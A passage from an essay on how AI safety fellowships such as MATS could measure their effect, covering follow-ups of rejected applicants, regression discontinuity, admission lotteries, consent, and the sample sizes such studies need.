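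A funder can still use the comparison near the cut-off to decide whether to pay for more places, since these would go to marginal applicants. A programme needs other evidence to learn about the strongest applicants. MATS reports that three mentors dropped out before or during its summer 2026 round. Any very strong applicants who lost a place as a result would make a good comparison group, though there may be very few.

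Near misses and fellows may also compete for the same jobs. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 100 jobs, and each group would get 50 without the fellowship. If the fellowship helps fellows get 60, near misses get 40. Comparing the two groups would show a benefit of 20 percentage points, although the field would have the same number of researchers. Programmes could check for this by asking employers who the next-best candidate was and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

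### The programme's effect and its false negatives

A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have done well with the programme. Following up rejected applicants shows who did well without it, a group that overlaps with the false negatives but is not the same. Suppose 100 applicants are close to the cut-off and none would be harmed by taking part.

| What would happen | Applicants |
|---|---|
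| They do well with or without the fellowship | 30 |
| They do well only with the fellowship | 20 |
| They do not do well either way | 50 |

If the programme rejects all 100, a follow-up will find 30 successful people. It will miss another 20 who would have done well as fellows, so the true number of false negatives is 50. Losing the 20 is more serious because the 30, though also underrated by the assessment, reached the same point without help.

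Now suppose the programme admits half of the 100 by lottery. About 25 of the 50 fellows will do well, compared with 15 of the 50 who were rejected. The programme's effect is the difference between these rates, 20 percentage points. The fellows' success rate, 50%, is the best estimate of the share of rejected people who were false negatives. A programme could therefore have no effect and still reject many people who would have done well, or have a large effect and a very accurate assessment.

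A lottery near the cut-off can't show how many false negatives are among applicants with much lower scores. A programme can get a minimum figure by following up a random sample of them. In summer 2026, about 2,000 MATS applicants were neither offered a place nor ranked by a stream. If MATS looked up 200 of them and found eight doing good research in the field, its best estimate for the whole group would be about 80 people, with a plausible range of 35 to 155. That could easily be more than the number of false negatives among the 63 people who were ranked but got no offer, because the unranked group is so much larger.

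Such a sample would also help MATS check its assessment. Mentors rate only the people who get in, which is why MATS can learn so little about its coding test from their ratings. Jobs and publications can be tracked for rejected applicants too, so MATS could compare these outcomes with scores across the whole range of applicants. It should still analyse fellows and rejected applicants separately at first, since the fellowship may have helped the high scorers.

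### How to run a follow-up

A programme should start by recording every applicant's scores and rankings from each round, along with the cut-off and the reason for any exception. Exceptions matter because regression discontinuity assumes that applicants just above and just below the cut-off are alike. If staff quietly move their favourites above it, the comparison will make the programme look better than it is.

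It also needs permission, because applicants gave their data for an admissions decision. Thomas-Walters advises getting fresh consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using the data, which data-protection law accepts as a basis. The analysts should work from data without names and report nothing about individuals. In future rounds, the application form can include a tick box for consent, which is better than asking later, when rejected applicants who are doing badly may be the least willing to agree.

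Staff should choose the outcomes before they look up any applicants. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety after 18 months as the main measure and publications as a second one. Neither an extension of the same fellowship nor a place on another one should count as a job. The programme should publish its definitions and planned analysis in advance, so that it can't drop the study if the results are disappointing. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in should then classify the outcomes, as far as a public CV allows.

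The follow-up should include all the near misses and a random sample of clear rejections. Some near misses will get in at the next attempt, especially now that MATS runs three rounds a year. Analysts should still count everyone in the group set by their first decision, because leaving out those who later get in would remove many of the strongest people from the comparison group. They should then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in attendance, as the exam-school study did.

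A programme can then add a small lottery. For example, it could reserve six places in each round and fill them by drawing at random from 12 applicants whom mentors consider equally good. It would have to tell applicants in advance. One commenter suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate saying they had met the required standard. If employers trusted the certificate, it would reduce the harm to those applicants, and comparing the two groups would show more clearly what fellows gain from training and contacts rather than from the fellowship's name.

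A fellowship could also use a randomised waiting list, offering some applicants a place now and others a place in the next round. The UK government's Evaluation Task Force, in *Evaluation Academy* (2025), used this design to test a course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods. It measured their confidence in teaching and the size of their professional networks. A waiting list is kinder than rejection, but the comparison lasts only until the second group starts. It would suit a research task that both groups complete after four months, but not a study of careers.

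### How many people a study needs

Most single cohorts are too small to give a clear answer. Suppose a study compares two groups of *n* people, and a share *p* of them succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be at least about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives the results when about half the people succeed. If a lottery decided who got in, a simple comparison of those admitted and those rejected is fair. Regression discontinuity also has to separate the effect of the programme from the gradual rise in ability with the score. If scores are evenly spread and the analysis fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff, regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people as a lottery for the same precision.

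| People in each group | Detectable difference, lottery | Detectable difference, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points | 51 points |
| 120 | 18 points | 36 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 23 points |
| 1,200 | 6 points | 11 points |

Narrowly winning the Dutch early-career grant raised a scientist's chance of becoming a full professor by nine percentage points. A fellowship of a few months could have an effect that large, which would be valuable, but a study of one cohort would probably not detect it. If the success rate were five points higher among 60 fellows than among 60 near misses, the 95% confidence interval would run from −13 to +23 points. The programme should report that range and not conclude that the fellowship has no effect.

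Measuring how quickly people find a first job is a little easier. If that time has a standard deviation of nine months, a lottery with 60 people in each group could detect a difference of about 4.6 months, and one with 300 could detect about two. Differences in rare successes are much harder to detect. If 2% of near misses and 4% of fellows founded an organisation, the study would need about 1,100 people in each group. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. For cases like that, detailed interviews with founders and early funders will probably be more useful than statistics.

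The choice of cut-off matters as much as the number of people. At MATS, the composite score decides who reaches the final stage, but applicants who only just reach it are unlikely to get an offer. If one in ten did, which is probably an overestimate, and the fellowship raised success rates by 20 percentage points, the success rate just above that cut-off would be only two points higher than just below it. A regression discontinuity would need about 39,000 people on each side to detect this difference. MATS should therefore compare people who narrowly got an offer with those next in line for the same stream.

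With about 63 such near misses per round, MATS would need roughly five rounds to reach 300, or less than two years at three rounds a year. Six lottery places a round would give only 18 people in each group per year, so one programme could not learn much from its own lottery. If ten fellowships of similar length ran the same lottery three times a year, they would have 180 people in each group after one year and 360 after two. They would first have to agree on which outcomes to measure, and the result would be an average across programmes, so it could not show which of the ten worked best.
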